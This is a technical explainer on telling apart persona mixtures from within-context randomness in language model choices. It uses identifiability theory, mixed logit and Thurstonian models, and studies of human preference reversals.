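# What single and repeated answers can show about hidden variation in language model choices

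## What are the two explanations when a language model splits its choices?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of writing to continue text. People use these models to answer questions, hold conversations and, increasingly, stand in for human respondents in surveys and experiments. When asked the same question many times, a model will often give different answers. For instance, it may pick option A in half of the runs and option B in the other half.

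There are two explanations for a split like that. The runs may differ in character, with some choosing like a cautious person who always picks A and others like a gambler who always picks B. Or the runs may all be alike, with each choice made at random. A mix of the two is also possible. Economists and survey researchers studied the same problem in people long before language models existed, and they developed most of the tools for it.

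### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it formally as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The context includes whatever the model has already written. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this a hundred or so times for a paragraph. The randomness comes from the draw, because the model computes the same probabilities each time for a given context, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

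Most systems have a setting, called temperature, that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as a parameter that controls the randomness of a model's predictions. The usual rule divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature $T$ before converting scores into probabilities. If A has probability $p$ and B has $1-p$ at temperature 1, the odds of A against B at temperature $T$ become $(p/(1-p))^{1/T}$. If $p = 0.8$, the odds are 4 to 1 at temperature 1. They rise to 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5, where A's probability is about 0.94, and fall to 2 to 1 at temperature 2, where it is about 0.67. An exact tie stays a tie at any temperature above zero, because the odds are 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. Experimenters cannot always change the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model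 ignores the setting.

Nothing carries over from one run to the next unless someone sends it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude from their own software, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation with every request. That conversation may include earlier replies attributed to Claude that it never wrote. (An optional beta feature lets the server store a conversation, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.) A programmer who sends only the original prompt makes a *fresh call*, a new run with no information from earlier runs. A *single-shot answer* is one answer taken from a fresh call whose context is then discarded.

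### Three accounts of one fifty-fifty split

Suppose a prompt offers a choice between 40 dollars for certain (A) and a coin toss for 100 dollars (B), and asks for a few sentences of reasoning before the choice. Over 10,000 fresh calls, the model picks A in 50% of them. The prompt never changes, but the reasoning does, so the context just before the choice differs from run to run. (If the choice had to be the very first token, every fresh call would share one context and one set of probabilities.)

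Write $p$ for the *choice probability*, here the chance that the model picks A in a given context. At least three accounts produce the 50%:

- **Account U.** In every context, $p = 0.5$.
- **Account D.** In half of the contexts $p = 1$, and in the other half $p = 0$.
- **Account M.** In half of the contexts $p = 0.2$, and in the other half $p = 0.8$.

Account D is a pure *persona mixture*. A persona is a stable character or set of dispositions from which a model's answers in a context appear to come, and under the persona-mixture hypothesis, different contexts express personas with different choice probabilities. In account D, one kind of context produces a persona that always takes the sure money, and the other produces a persona that always gambles. In account U, all the variation is *within-persona randomness*, the variation that remains when the persona stays fixed. Account M combines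 the two, with a cautious persona and a bold one that each go against their usual leaning one time in five.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a conversational model as maintaining a distribution of characters, or personas, that fit the text so far, which narrows as the conversation continues. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions chooses an object at the start, whereas a model generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers and, when the guesser gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with the earlier answers. Whether any persona is in place before the model answers is therefore a separate question, and the three accounts assume only that $p$ may differ from context to context.

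Statisticians can write such accounts as mixture models. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) describes data generated in two random steps. The first selects a component, which is itself a probability distribution, and the second draws the observations from that component. For a choice between A and B, a single number, $p$, describes each component. The *mixing distribution* describes how $p$ varies across contexts (or across people, in a survey). Account U puts all the weight on 0.5, account D puts half on 0 and half on 1, and account M puts half on 0.2 and half on 0.8. The three mixing distributions have the same average but very different spreads.

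Changing the temperature can move a model from one account towards another. If the experimenter halves the temperature for the choice token alone, the probabilities of A in account M's contexts go from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.06 and 0.94, which is close to account D. The share of A over many fresh calls stays at one half.

Much of the work in this field also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the respondent is given, one answer carries no information about another. The respondent is whatever the researcher holds fixed while answers repeat, such as a person in a survey or, here, a context. Consider several answers from the same context in account M. If an observer doesn't know which kind of context it is, a first answer of A makes the bold persona less likely and another A more likely. If the observer already knows that $p = 0.8$, the first answer adds no information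 about the others. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) bases a large family of results on assumptions of this kind.

Language models can break this assumption. In one treatment of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten decisions in a row under instructions to choose with stated probabilities, and each model could see its earlier choices. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used those earlier choices to fill quotas. If a model fills quotas, an earlier answer changes the chances of the next one even if the persona stays the same.

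### What depends on the difference

Picking A half the time and B half the time does not by itself show that the chooser is indifferent between them. According to Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, a choice reveals only that the chooser weakly prefers the chosen action, meaning that she likes it at least as well as every other action open to her. Under account U, indifference between the sure money and the gamble is at least a possible reading. Under account D, that reading is wrong in every context, because each run has a firm preference and the apparent indifference comes only from averaging the runs. Under account M, each context has a leaning, which the average hides.

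Even if account U is correct, the model is not necessarily indifferent, because language models do not reliably turn the weights on options into matching choice frequencies. When *Do Language Models Mix?* set unequal probabilities for two actions, Gemma 4 chose the action with the higher probability in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Raising the temperature did not bring any of the experiment's open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to the prescribed frequencies. If a model behaves like this when told to choose A 70% of the time, there is little reason to treat how often it chooses an option as a measure of how strongly it prefers that option.

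Results like these also make account D more plausible than it may seem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 50 repeated calls for each of 100 combinations of a persona description and an opinion question. In 57 combinations the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 the most common answer came up in more than 90% of the calls. So very little randomness may remain once a prompt has fixed a character. However, the experimenters wrote these characters into the prompt, so the counts do not show which characters appear, or how often, when a prompt leaves that open.

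The more practical concern is predicting later answers in a conversation. Suppose a user gets an A and asks for a second choice in the same conversation, and the first answer does not itself influence the second. Under account U, the chance of another A is 0.5, regardless of the first answer. Under account D, it is 1. Under account M, the first A is evidence about the context: 80% of all As come from contexts with $p = 0.8$ and 20% from contexts with $p = 0.2$, so the chance of another A is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. As the run of As grows, this chance approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. A company that tests its assistant with thousands of fresh calls and reports "50% A" therefore tells customers very little about what to expect in a long conversation.

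Accounts D and U also differ on whether a set of runs resembles a population. Under account D, a thousand runs are like a poll of a thousand people with settled views, whereas under account U they are like one undecided person answering a thousand times, and extra runs only add more answers from that person. Human samples probably fit account M best. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises survey theory as treating an answer as partly a stable property of the person and partly error, so people both differ from one another and waver in their own answers.

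Researchers who use language models as synthetic survey respondents often assume that each run is like a person drawn from a group. Suchecki and Florès tested this assumption with 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Real people who share a profile still disagree considerably. When the model answered repeatedly for the same profile, its answers varied only 12% as much as those people's answers. Varying the profile may not close the gap either. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), each of 30 responses to an item used a different persona description, and the answers still varied less than human ones. Both findings are evidence against treating runs as people by default. They don't establish which explanation is right for a model that does split 50–50, because varying too little is a different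 problem from splitting evenly.

### When more data cannot help

Whether collecting more runs can help us choose between the two accounts depends on a distinction that Manski explains with a mirror. In his example, an observer who knows nothing of optics sees a person and a reflection move together. The observer can't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Watching for longer doesn't help, because every further movement fits all three possibilities equally well. The observer needs to know something about optics or about people.

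What the observer lacks is called *identifiability*, a term the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in a 1949 article that Manski quotes in *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*. Koopmans asked his readers to suppose that they had full knowledge of the probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and then to ask what would remain unsettled. Lewbel (2018) gives a definition in *The Identification Zoo*. Let $\varphi$ stand for everything that unlimited amounts of the available type of data would reveal. A quantity $\theta$ is identifiable if, given the model, no two different values of it lead to the same $\varphi$.

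Having too little data is a different problem. Suppose a researcher makes ten fresh calls and counts five As. The model's overall rate of A might be 0.5, but a rate of 0.7 would also give exactly five As about one time in ten. With ten thousand calls, the standard error of the share falls to 0.005, so a share still near one half would rule out a rate of 0.7. The overall rate was already identifiable, and the researcher only needed more calls to estimate it precisely.

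Both the type of data and the model, meaning the researcher's assumptions, matter in Lewbel's definition. A researcher who assumes that $p$ is the same in every context can infer $p$ from the share of A. But account U then follows from that assumption, so someone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

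Without such an assumption, single-shot answers yield only the share of A, which is one half under all three accounts. A short proof shows that the problem extends well beyond these three. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) argues that larger samples make the inferences researchers can already draw more precise, but new kinds of inference require either new knowledge about the population or a new sampling process. For the model choosing between the sure money and the coin toss, the new process could simply be to keep the context and draw the choice again.

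## Why can single answers not tell the two explanations apart?

In each new call with the money-or-gamble prompt, the model's reasoning sets the choice probability $p$, and the model then picks A with that probability. The experimenter records only the pick.

### The proof

Let $Y = 1$ if a call returns A and $Y = 0$ if it returns B. Averaging over all the contexts that might come up gives

$$P(Y = 1) = E[p] = \mu.$$

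$Y$ has only two possible values, so $\mu$ determines its distribution. Because separate calls are independent, any particular sequence of $n$ answers containing $k$ As has probability $\mu^k(1-\mu)^{n-k}$. This probability depends on the mixing distribution only through its mean, $\mu$. Two mixing distributions with the same mean therefore give every data set the same probability, however many answers it contains.

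This applies to accounts U, D and M, which all have a mean of one half. Someone who thinks account D is twice as likely as account U before the first call should still think so after a million calls.

Every call draws a new context, so the personas mix as thoroughly within a batch of calls as between batches. A mixture therefore adds no extra scatter to the number of As per batch. In batches of 100 calls, that number has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 under all three accounts. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Experts Don't Cheat* about programs that predict uncertain outcomes. A program may give a coin a 50% chance of heads because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The variance of a single toss is the same in both cases.

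Exact token probabilities don't solve the problem either. Suppose the prompt demands the letter immediately and the software reports that the model gave A a probability of 0.5. This is the figure that endless fresh calls would approach, so the experimenter has learned $\mu$ without sampling error and nothing more. If several characters $z$ fit the prompt, as in the account by Shanahan and colleagues, then

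$$P(A \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{prompt})\,P(A \mid z, \text{prompt}),$$

and many combinations of terms on the right add up to 0.5. Reading the probability of A after the model has written its reasoning is different. That number is $p$ for one particular context, which the experimenter could otherwise learn only by repeating the choice many times from that context.

### The same split in bits

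Information theory gives another way to write the result. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of one bit. If $Z$ stands for the kind of context, then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;Z) + H(Y \mid Z).$$

The first term on the right, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that would disappear if someone revealed the context. The second is the uncertainty that would remain. Single answers determine the total but not how it divides:

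| Account | Total, $H(Y)$ | Due to the context, $I(Y;Z)$ | Left within the context, $H(Y \mid Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| M | 1 bit | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use this formula to study predictions from X-rays. In their example, a program gives each scan in a set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. All the scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, but the program cannot distinguish the two halves. If each scan comes with one doctor's label, the labels split evenly in both cases, and Ahdritz and colleagues write that there is "no hope of telling them apart". The same algebra applies to a language model, except that the hidden variable is the persona rather than a feature of the scan.

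### More options and more questions

Adding options does not make the two explanations distinguishable. With three options, each context has three choice probabilities that sum to one, and single answers show only the averages of these probabilities across contexts. Suppose A, B and C receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers. The model may choose with those probabilities in every context, or it may always choose A in half of the contexts, always B in 30% and always C in 20%.

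Asking many questions doesn't help either if each is asked in a fresh call. Suppose a second prompt offers a slow, safe road and a fast, risky one, and the model picks the safe road half the time. The personas that take the sure money may also take the safe road, or caution about money may be unrelated to caution about roads. Both possibilities give the same two averages, because no call contains an answer to both questions. A 500-question questionnaire run this way produces 500 averages but doesn't show which answers go together.

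### Working women and the 40% question

Labour economists faced this problem with the participation rate, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. In *Life-Cycle Labor Force Participation of Married Women*, Goldin (1983) considers a rate of 40% among married women. It could mean that 40% of them are always in the labour force and the rest never are, or that each woman spends 40% of her life in it. She calls these two extremes perfect heterogeneity and perfect homogeneity. They correspond respectively to accounts D and U with an average of 0.4.

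In the 1960s, the economist Jacob Mincer assumed that the average rate at which a group of women worked was also the share of her life that a randomly selected woman in the group would work. In a 1973 comment on Mincer's model, Yoram Ben-Porath pointed out that cross-section data, which record many women at one time, fit either of two extremes, whether all the women work the same share of their lives or some always work and the others never do. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, compares the first extreme to people drawing balls from identical urns and the second to people whose urns are all red or all black.

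If participation stays at 40% for twenty years and women are homogeneous, each woman builds up about eight years of experience. Under perfect heterogeneity, the women at work have all twenty years and the others have none. Goldin expected working women to earn more in the second case, because they would have more experience and would have chosen occupations with a long career in mind.

Answering the question required evidence about the same women at different times, which participation rates don't provide, however many are collected. Goldin used work histories that the US Women's Bureau collected in 1939. Among married women born between 1891 and 1900, 86% of those in the labour force that year had worked at least half of the years since they first started, compared with only 19% of those outside it. Women's work was therefore much closer to heterogeneity than Mincer's assumption implied,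 although neither extreme was right.

### What the average rules out

Single answers do put limits on the mixture, and these limits require no assumption about its shape. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, $p^2$ is never larger than $p$, so $E[p^2] \le \mu$ and

$$0 \le \mathrm{Var}(p) \le \mu(1-\mu).$$

The variance in choice probability across contexts is zero when every context has the same probability and largest when each context fully determines the choice. This maximum is 0.25 at $\mu = 0.5$, the highest for any $\mu$, so an even split limits the possible variance least. At $\mu = 0.99$ the maximum is 0.0099.

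A lopsided average also limits how common unusual contexts can be. Suppose the model picks A 99% of the time, so the average probability of B is 0.01. If the model picks B with probability 0.5 or more in a share $s$ of contexts, those contexts alone contribute at least $0.5s$ to the average. So $0.5s \le 0.01$, and $s$ is at most 2%. This limit follows from Markov's inequality and cannot be tightened, because a model that picks A and B with equal probability in 2% of contexts and always picks A in the rest would pick A exactly 99% of the time on average. If the model picks A 90% of the time, the limit is 20%. If it picks A 50% of the time, the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing.

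The limit applies to the true average, so it must also account for sampling error. Ten Bs in 1,000 calls are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7% at the 95% confidence level. The limit on the share of contexts in which the model picks B at least half the time then rises to about 3.4%.

If a model avoids a harmful action B 99% of the time on average, that figure does not show how the B choices are spread across contexts. If every context picks B one time in a hundred, and earlier choices do not affect later ones, about 63% of conversations with a hundred such choices will contain at least one B. If instead one context in a hundred always picks B, 99% of conversations will contain no B, and in the other 1% every choice will be B. A company would presumably want different safeguards in the two cases.

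### Getting further by assumption

Economists who observe only one choice per person often learn more by assuming more about how people choose. A common tool is the *mixed logit* (or random coefficients logit). Each chooser has tastes, such as how much an extra dollar matters to her. An option's value to her is the sum of its attributes, weighted by her tastes, plus random noise, and she takes the option with the higher value. The model assumes the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, if $x$ is the difference in attributes between A and B and $\beta$ is her taste, she chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. The share of choosers facing $x$ who choose A is the average of this probability over everyone's $\beta$.

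Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that these shares determine the whole distribution of tastes. They assume no particular shape for that distribution, and it is enough for the attributes to vary over a small range. Within this model, then, one choice per person does separate differences in taste from noise.

The result does not contradict the proof above, because the result requires the distribution of the noise to be known in advance. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) describes the result as assuming a known distribution for the random intercept, the part of an option's value that does not come from its listed attributes. With only one choice per person, a lifelong preference for A and a passing whim would both be part of that intercept.

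The choice between sure money and a coin toss for 100 dollars shows what this means in practice. Let the sure amount $s$ vary, and suppose that the share of choosers who take it is exactly $1/(1+e^{-(s-40)/10})$. That is 27% at 30 dollars, 50% at 40 and 73% at 50. At least three populations produce this curve:

- Everyone has the same cut-off of 40 dollars, and logistic noise with a scale of 10 dollars blurs each decision.
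- Nobody's decisions are noisy, and the cut-offs differ from person to person, following a logistic distribution with a scale of 10 dollars.
- The cut-offs differ somewhat less, following a bell-shaped curve called the hyperbolic secant distribution, and logistic noise with a scale of 5 dollars blurs each decision.

The three curves agree exactly at every amount, so varying the amount does not separate the populations. A researcher who assumes noise with a scale of 10 will conclude that everyone is alike, while one who assumes no noise will conclude that people have firm views that differ.

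The difficulty returns when the researcher doesn't assume a shape for the taste distribution. According to *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009), different taste distributions can produce the same choice probabilities unless the researcher adds further restrictions. Even with enough restrictions, *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) shows that quantities such as the median taste are not "regularly" identified, so estimates of them improve more slowly with extra data than an ordinary average does.

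The logit suits language models better than people in one respect, because the shape of the noise in a model's final draw is known. Drawing a token at temperature 1 is mathematically equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to every token's score and taking the highest. However, the mixed logit also requires the score to be a weighted sum of the attributes, and a language model's scores need not be. If the score can be any function of the sure amount, identical contexts can reproduce any curve that a mixture of personas can.

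### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model of this general kind to study what language models value. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and combined the counts into a probability $P(x \succ y)$ that the model prefers $x$ to $y$. The ten runs of a prompt are ten single-shot answers rather than repeated answers from one respondent, and they only make the estimate of an average more precise.

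The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ (here $\mu$ is an average utility, not an average choice probability). Write $d$ for the gap between the two means, $x$'s minus $y$'s, and $s^2$ for the sum of the two variances. If the utilities are independent, then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s),$$

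with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the probability is about 0.76.

The fitted variance can represent one evaluator whose opinion of an outcome wavers from call to call, disagreement between personas with fixed opinions, or any mix of the two. The formula stays the same if each call brings up a persona that has fixed utilities for all 500 outcomes, drawn from the same normal distributions, and always picks the outcome it prefers. In that case, 0.76 is the share of personas that always prefer $x$.

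This ambiguity goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who devised the model for judgements of things like weights and handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he first applies his equation to one observer who judges the same pair many times, then extends it to a group whose members each judge every pair once. He thought the extension was safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens, as a mixture of sharply different personas would be.

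A good fit does not show which explanation is right. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fits on held-out comparisons by checking whether the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the language model chose more often. The formula predicts $x$ whenever $\mu(x)$ is larger than $\mu(y)$, whatever the variances are, so this test cannot show what the variances mean. They also found that the largest models had preference cycles, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in under 1% of the triples they sampled. This is good evidence that average preferences fall into a consistent order, but not that there is a single evaluator, since the population of firm personas just described would produce averages in the same order.

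Later studies use the same method and have the same ambiguity. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each and, following Mazeika and colleagues, treated the variation at temperature 1 as the natural randomness of the model's responses. The 102,960 calls cannot show whether that description is right. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required each of its 28 fits to predict more than 85% of held-out choices correctly, and all of them did. This requirement also tests only whether a fit predicts which outcome the model chooses, not where the variation comes from.

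*Utility Engineering* reports a case in which an even split hides consistent choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaging over the two orders gives 50% for each option, although within each order the model chose the same option every time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, which is reasonable because GPT-4o took the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car in both orders when it fell to $1,000. Averaging over orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. They could investigate the pattern because they had set the order and knew which one each answer came from. Nobody has a similar record of which persona, if any, produced each answer.

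In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues also created a persona mixture on purpose. To give a language model less partisan values, they simulated a citizens' assembly, with six characters per question based on US census profiles. Each character cast one vote, and the share of votes became the target probability for training a smaller model. The target is 0.5 whether three characters firmly favour each option or all six are undecided and their votes happen to split evenly. In both cases, the training pushes the smaller model towards giving each option a probability of one half.

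## What does a second answer from the same respondent show?

Single answers give the average choice probability $\mu$ but not how much that probability varies across contexts. Suppose the experimenter saves the reasoning from a fresh call with the money-or-gamble prompt. She draws a choice from the saved text, discards that choice, and draws another from the same text. Both answers come from the same respondent, which here is the context. She then repeats the process with a fresh call and new reasoning to collect another pair.

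### What a pair measures

If the two answers are conditionally independent, the chance that both are A in a context with choice probability $p$ is $p \times p$. Averaging over contexts gives

$$P(\text{both A}) = E[p^2].$$

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and single answers already supply the mean. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = P(\text{both A}) - \mu^2.$$

This holds for any mixing distribution, whatever its shape. A second formula shows how large the variance is relative to the total. The variance of a single answer, scored 1 for A and 0 for B, is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and it splits into two parts:

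$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)].$$

The first part comes from stable differences between contexts and the second from randomness within them. The second part is also half the share of mixed pairs, meaning pairs with one A and one B. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total that comes from stable differences:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

It runs from 0, when every context has the same choice probability, to 1, when every context determines the choice. The three accounts of the fifty-fifty split now differ:

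| Account | Both A | One of each | Both B | $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| M | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0.09 | 0.36 |

In account M, $E[p^2]$ is the average of $0.2^2$ and $0.8^2$, or 0.34. Subtracting 0.25 leaves a variance of 0.09, which is 36% of the total. The other 64% comes from the cautious and bold personas sometimes answering against their usual leanings. The two answers agree 68% of the time.

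The rate of agreement is easy to misread when the split is uneven. If a model picks A 90% of the time in every context, two answers agree in 82% of pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) although there are no personas at all. The intraclass correlation corrects for this, because it compares the share of mixed pairs with the share that chance would produce:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{P(\text{one of each})}{2\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

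With $\mu = 0.9$, chance alone makes 18% of pairs mixed, so $\rho$ is 0 at that rate. If only 9% are mixed, $\rho$ is 0.5.

A few pairs are enough to tell account D from account U. One mixed pair rules out account D, and under account U the chance that ten pairs all agree is one in 1,024. Estimating $\rho$ takes more pairs. When the split is even and $\rho$ is near zero, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. With a hundred pairs it is about 0.1, which is small enough to tell account M from account U but not to tell a $\rho$ of 0.36 from one of 0.45.

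The two answers must come from the same context. If an experimenter makes two fresh calls and treats them as a pair, both answers will be A with probability $\mu^2$ under every account, and the experimenter will always conclude that $\rho$ is zero. The formulas also require conditional independence, since a first answer that makes a matching second answer more likely would also raise $\rho$. They recover only the mean and variance of the mixing distribution, so mixtures that share both give the same distribution of pairs.

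### Why the question must be the same

Testing whether a respondent's choices are random requires repeating the same question, because answers to different questions can never show randomness.

Suppose each respondent answers $K$ different two-option questions once each. There are $2^K$ possible patterns of answers, and with unlimited data we could learn the probability of each one. Now imagine a population with one type of respondent for each pattern. Each type always gives its own pattern, and its share of the population equals the probability of that pattern. This population produces the same data. The construction works for any set of pattern probabilities, so no data of this kind can rule out a population in which every respondent's answers are fixed.

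Suppose that half of contexts produce a cautious persona, which chooses the safe option with probability 0.8 on both the money question and the road question, and half produce a bold one, which chooses it with probability 0.2. The model then gives two safe answers in 34% of contexts, two risky answers in 34%, and one of each in 32%. Four firm types, each of which always gives the same answer to a given question, can produce the same percentages if 16% always take the sure money and the fast road and another 16% always take the gamble and the slow road. More questions can be accommodated by adding more types. Twenty questions have about a million possible answer patterns, and the data are consistent with a firm type for each, even if a researcher may find that many types absurd.

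When a question is asked twice, a firm type must give the same answer both times, so two different answers can only come from a respondent whose answer varies.

The alternative is to assume a limited number of types. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which one person compares three gambles, two at a time, in 200 separate rounds. A model with two sets of true preferences, held in 66% and 34% of the rounds, fits the counts of the eight possible response patterns almost perfectly if the person also makes errors on 18% to 21% of choices. But eight error-free sets of preferences, with shares equal to the observed frequencies, would fit exactly. The error rates therefore result from allowing only two sets.

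Answers to different questions can still reveal that respondents differ. If conditional independence holds and people who take the sure money also tend to take the safe road, then choice probabilities must vary from person to person. But a lack of correlation between the two answers doesn't show that people have the same choice probabilities, because they may differ greatly on one question in a way unrelated to the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a hidden coin toss fixes the answer to one question, while the answers to another are fair coin tosses unrelated to it. Answers to the second question, however many, don't help predict the answer to the first, but a single answer to the first reveals what every later answer to it will be.

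This matters for methods that learn about a respondent from a long series of questions. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025), a language model trains on many people's question-and-answer records, then predicts a new person's answers and chooses the questions expected to be most informative. Wang and colleagues divide the uncertainty about a person into a part that more answers would remove and a part that would remain, which they attribute to random variation. If the questions never repeat, some of the remainder could be firm opinions that the person's other answers don't predict. This makes little difference when choosing the next question, but it means the remainder doesn't reliably measure how much the person wavers.

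### True preferences and errors in people

Psychologists have used repeated questions to separate preference from noise. The method grew out of a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted to know how many apparent changes of preference between two ways of evaluating a lottery could be mistakes. Some later versions assumed that people make errors at the same rate on every choice. Others allowed different rates but had more unknowns than the data could determine. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes how repetition solved this problem. If a person sees the same choice twice in one session, with other choices in between, the model treats any reversal as error.

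Let $q$ be the share of people who truly prefer the safe gamble, and let $e$, which is below one half, be the chance of choosing against one's true preference. Then

$$P(\text{safe twice}) = q(1-e)^2 + (1-q)e^2,$$

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2e(1-e).$$

Someone can choose the safe gamble twice by preferring it and making no errors, or by preferring the risky one and making two. The error rate $e$ follows from the share of people who switch. If 18% switch, $e$ is 0.10, and the first equation then gives $q$. The mixing distribution here has just two values, $1-e$ and $e$. Account M is the case where $q = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$.

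Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment that he and Gutierrez had published in 2007. Each of 327 people chose between five gambles, two at a time, which makes ten choices, and each choice appeared twice. These are the counts for one of the ten, with the numbers that two rival models predict:

| | Safe twice | Safe, then risky | Risky, then safe | Risky twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 165 | 26 | 42 | 94 |
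| If the two answers were independent | 121 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| True-and-error model | 165 | 34 | 34 | 94 |

In the fitted model, 64% of people truly prefer the safe gamble and the error rate is 12%. A chi-square test rejected independence for all ten choices. The smallest value was 76.75, against a threshold of 6.63 at the 1% level, and none of the values for the true-and-error model passed that threshold. The formula for $\rho$ gives values between 0.48 and 0.76 for the same counts, depending on the choice. So roughly half to three quarters of the variance came from stable differences between people, and the rest came from people answering the same question differently within one session.

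The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Four counts with a fixed total leave three free numbers, and the model uses two of them for $q$ and $e$. When people repeat themselves more than chance predicts, as they did here, the remaining number tests only whether the two kinds of reversal are equally common. Any mixture of choice probabilities passes that test if conditional independence holds. The counts support a substantial stable component, but not the claim that everyone has one of two preferences and the same error rate. In fact, Birnbaum found that people differed in how noisy they were. Among the 183 people who reversed at most one of their ten choices, estimated error rates were 4% or less, while among the other 144 they ran from 9% to 32%. (Sorting people by their reversals guarantees some gap, though hardly one of this size on every choice.)

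Estimating two error rates instead of one takes more than two answers per question, because two answers give only a mean and a variance, which cannot determine three unknowns. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, asked 220 people to judge each choice four times and fitted a model with two error rates per choice.

### The dispute over independence

The experiment was part of a debate about whether preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober had argued in 2011 that people's choices fit a mixture of transitive orders. In their model, a person draws a new preference order from the mixture for every choice, so repeated choices are independent. They tested it using only how often people chose each gamble in each pair.

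Birnbaum objected that these proportions don't show whether individual rounds are transitive. He constructed one set of a hundred rounds in which every round was transitive and another in which none was, and the proportions in the two sets were almost identical. Single-shot answers have the same problem. Birnbaum's remedy was to look at which answers occur together.

In Regenwetter's model, a preference lasts for one choice, while in Birnbaum's it lasts for at least a session. A language model's persona could likewise persist through a context or change with every answer. If it changed every time, repeated answers would be independent even though each came from a persona with firm views, and pairs would give $\rho = 0$. A low $\rho$ therefore shows that nothing stable carries over between answers, but it doesn't rule out personas.

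This disagreement is about variation within one person. The 327-person experiment does not settle it, because differences between people are enough to make a group's repeated answers correlated. There is less evidence about variation within one person. Regenwetter and his colleagues asked 18 people to make each choice 20 times. When Birnbaum reanalysed their data, he found that for 15 of the 18, two rounds of answers were less alike the further apart they were. Independent draws from the same distribution would not produce this pattern. He also cited people in another study who reversed all twenty of their choices between one part of the experiment and another, which independent draws would almost never produce.

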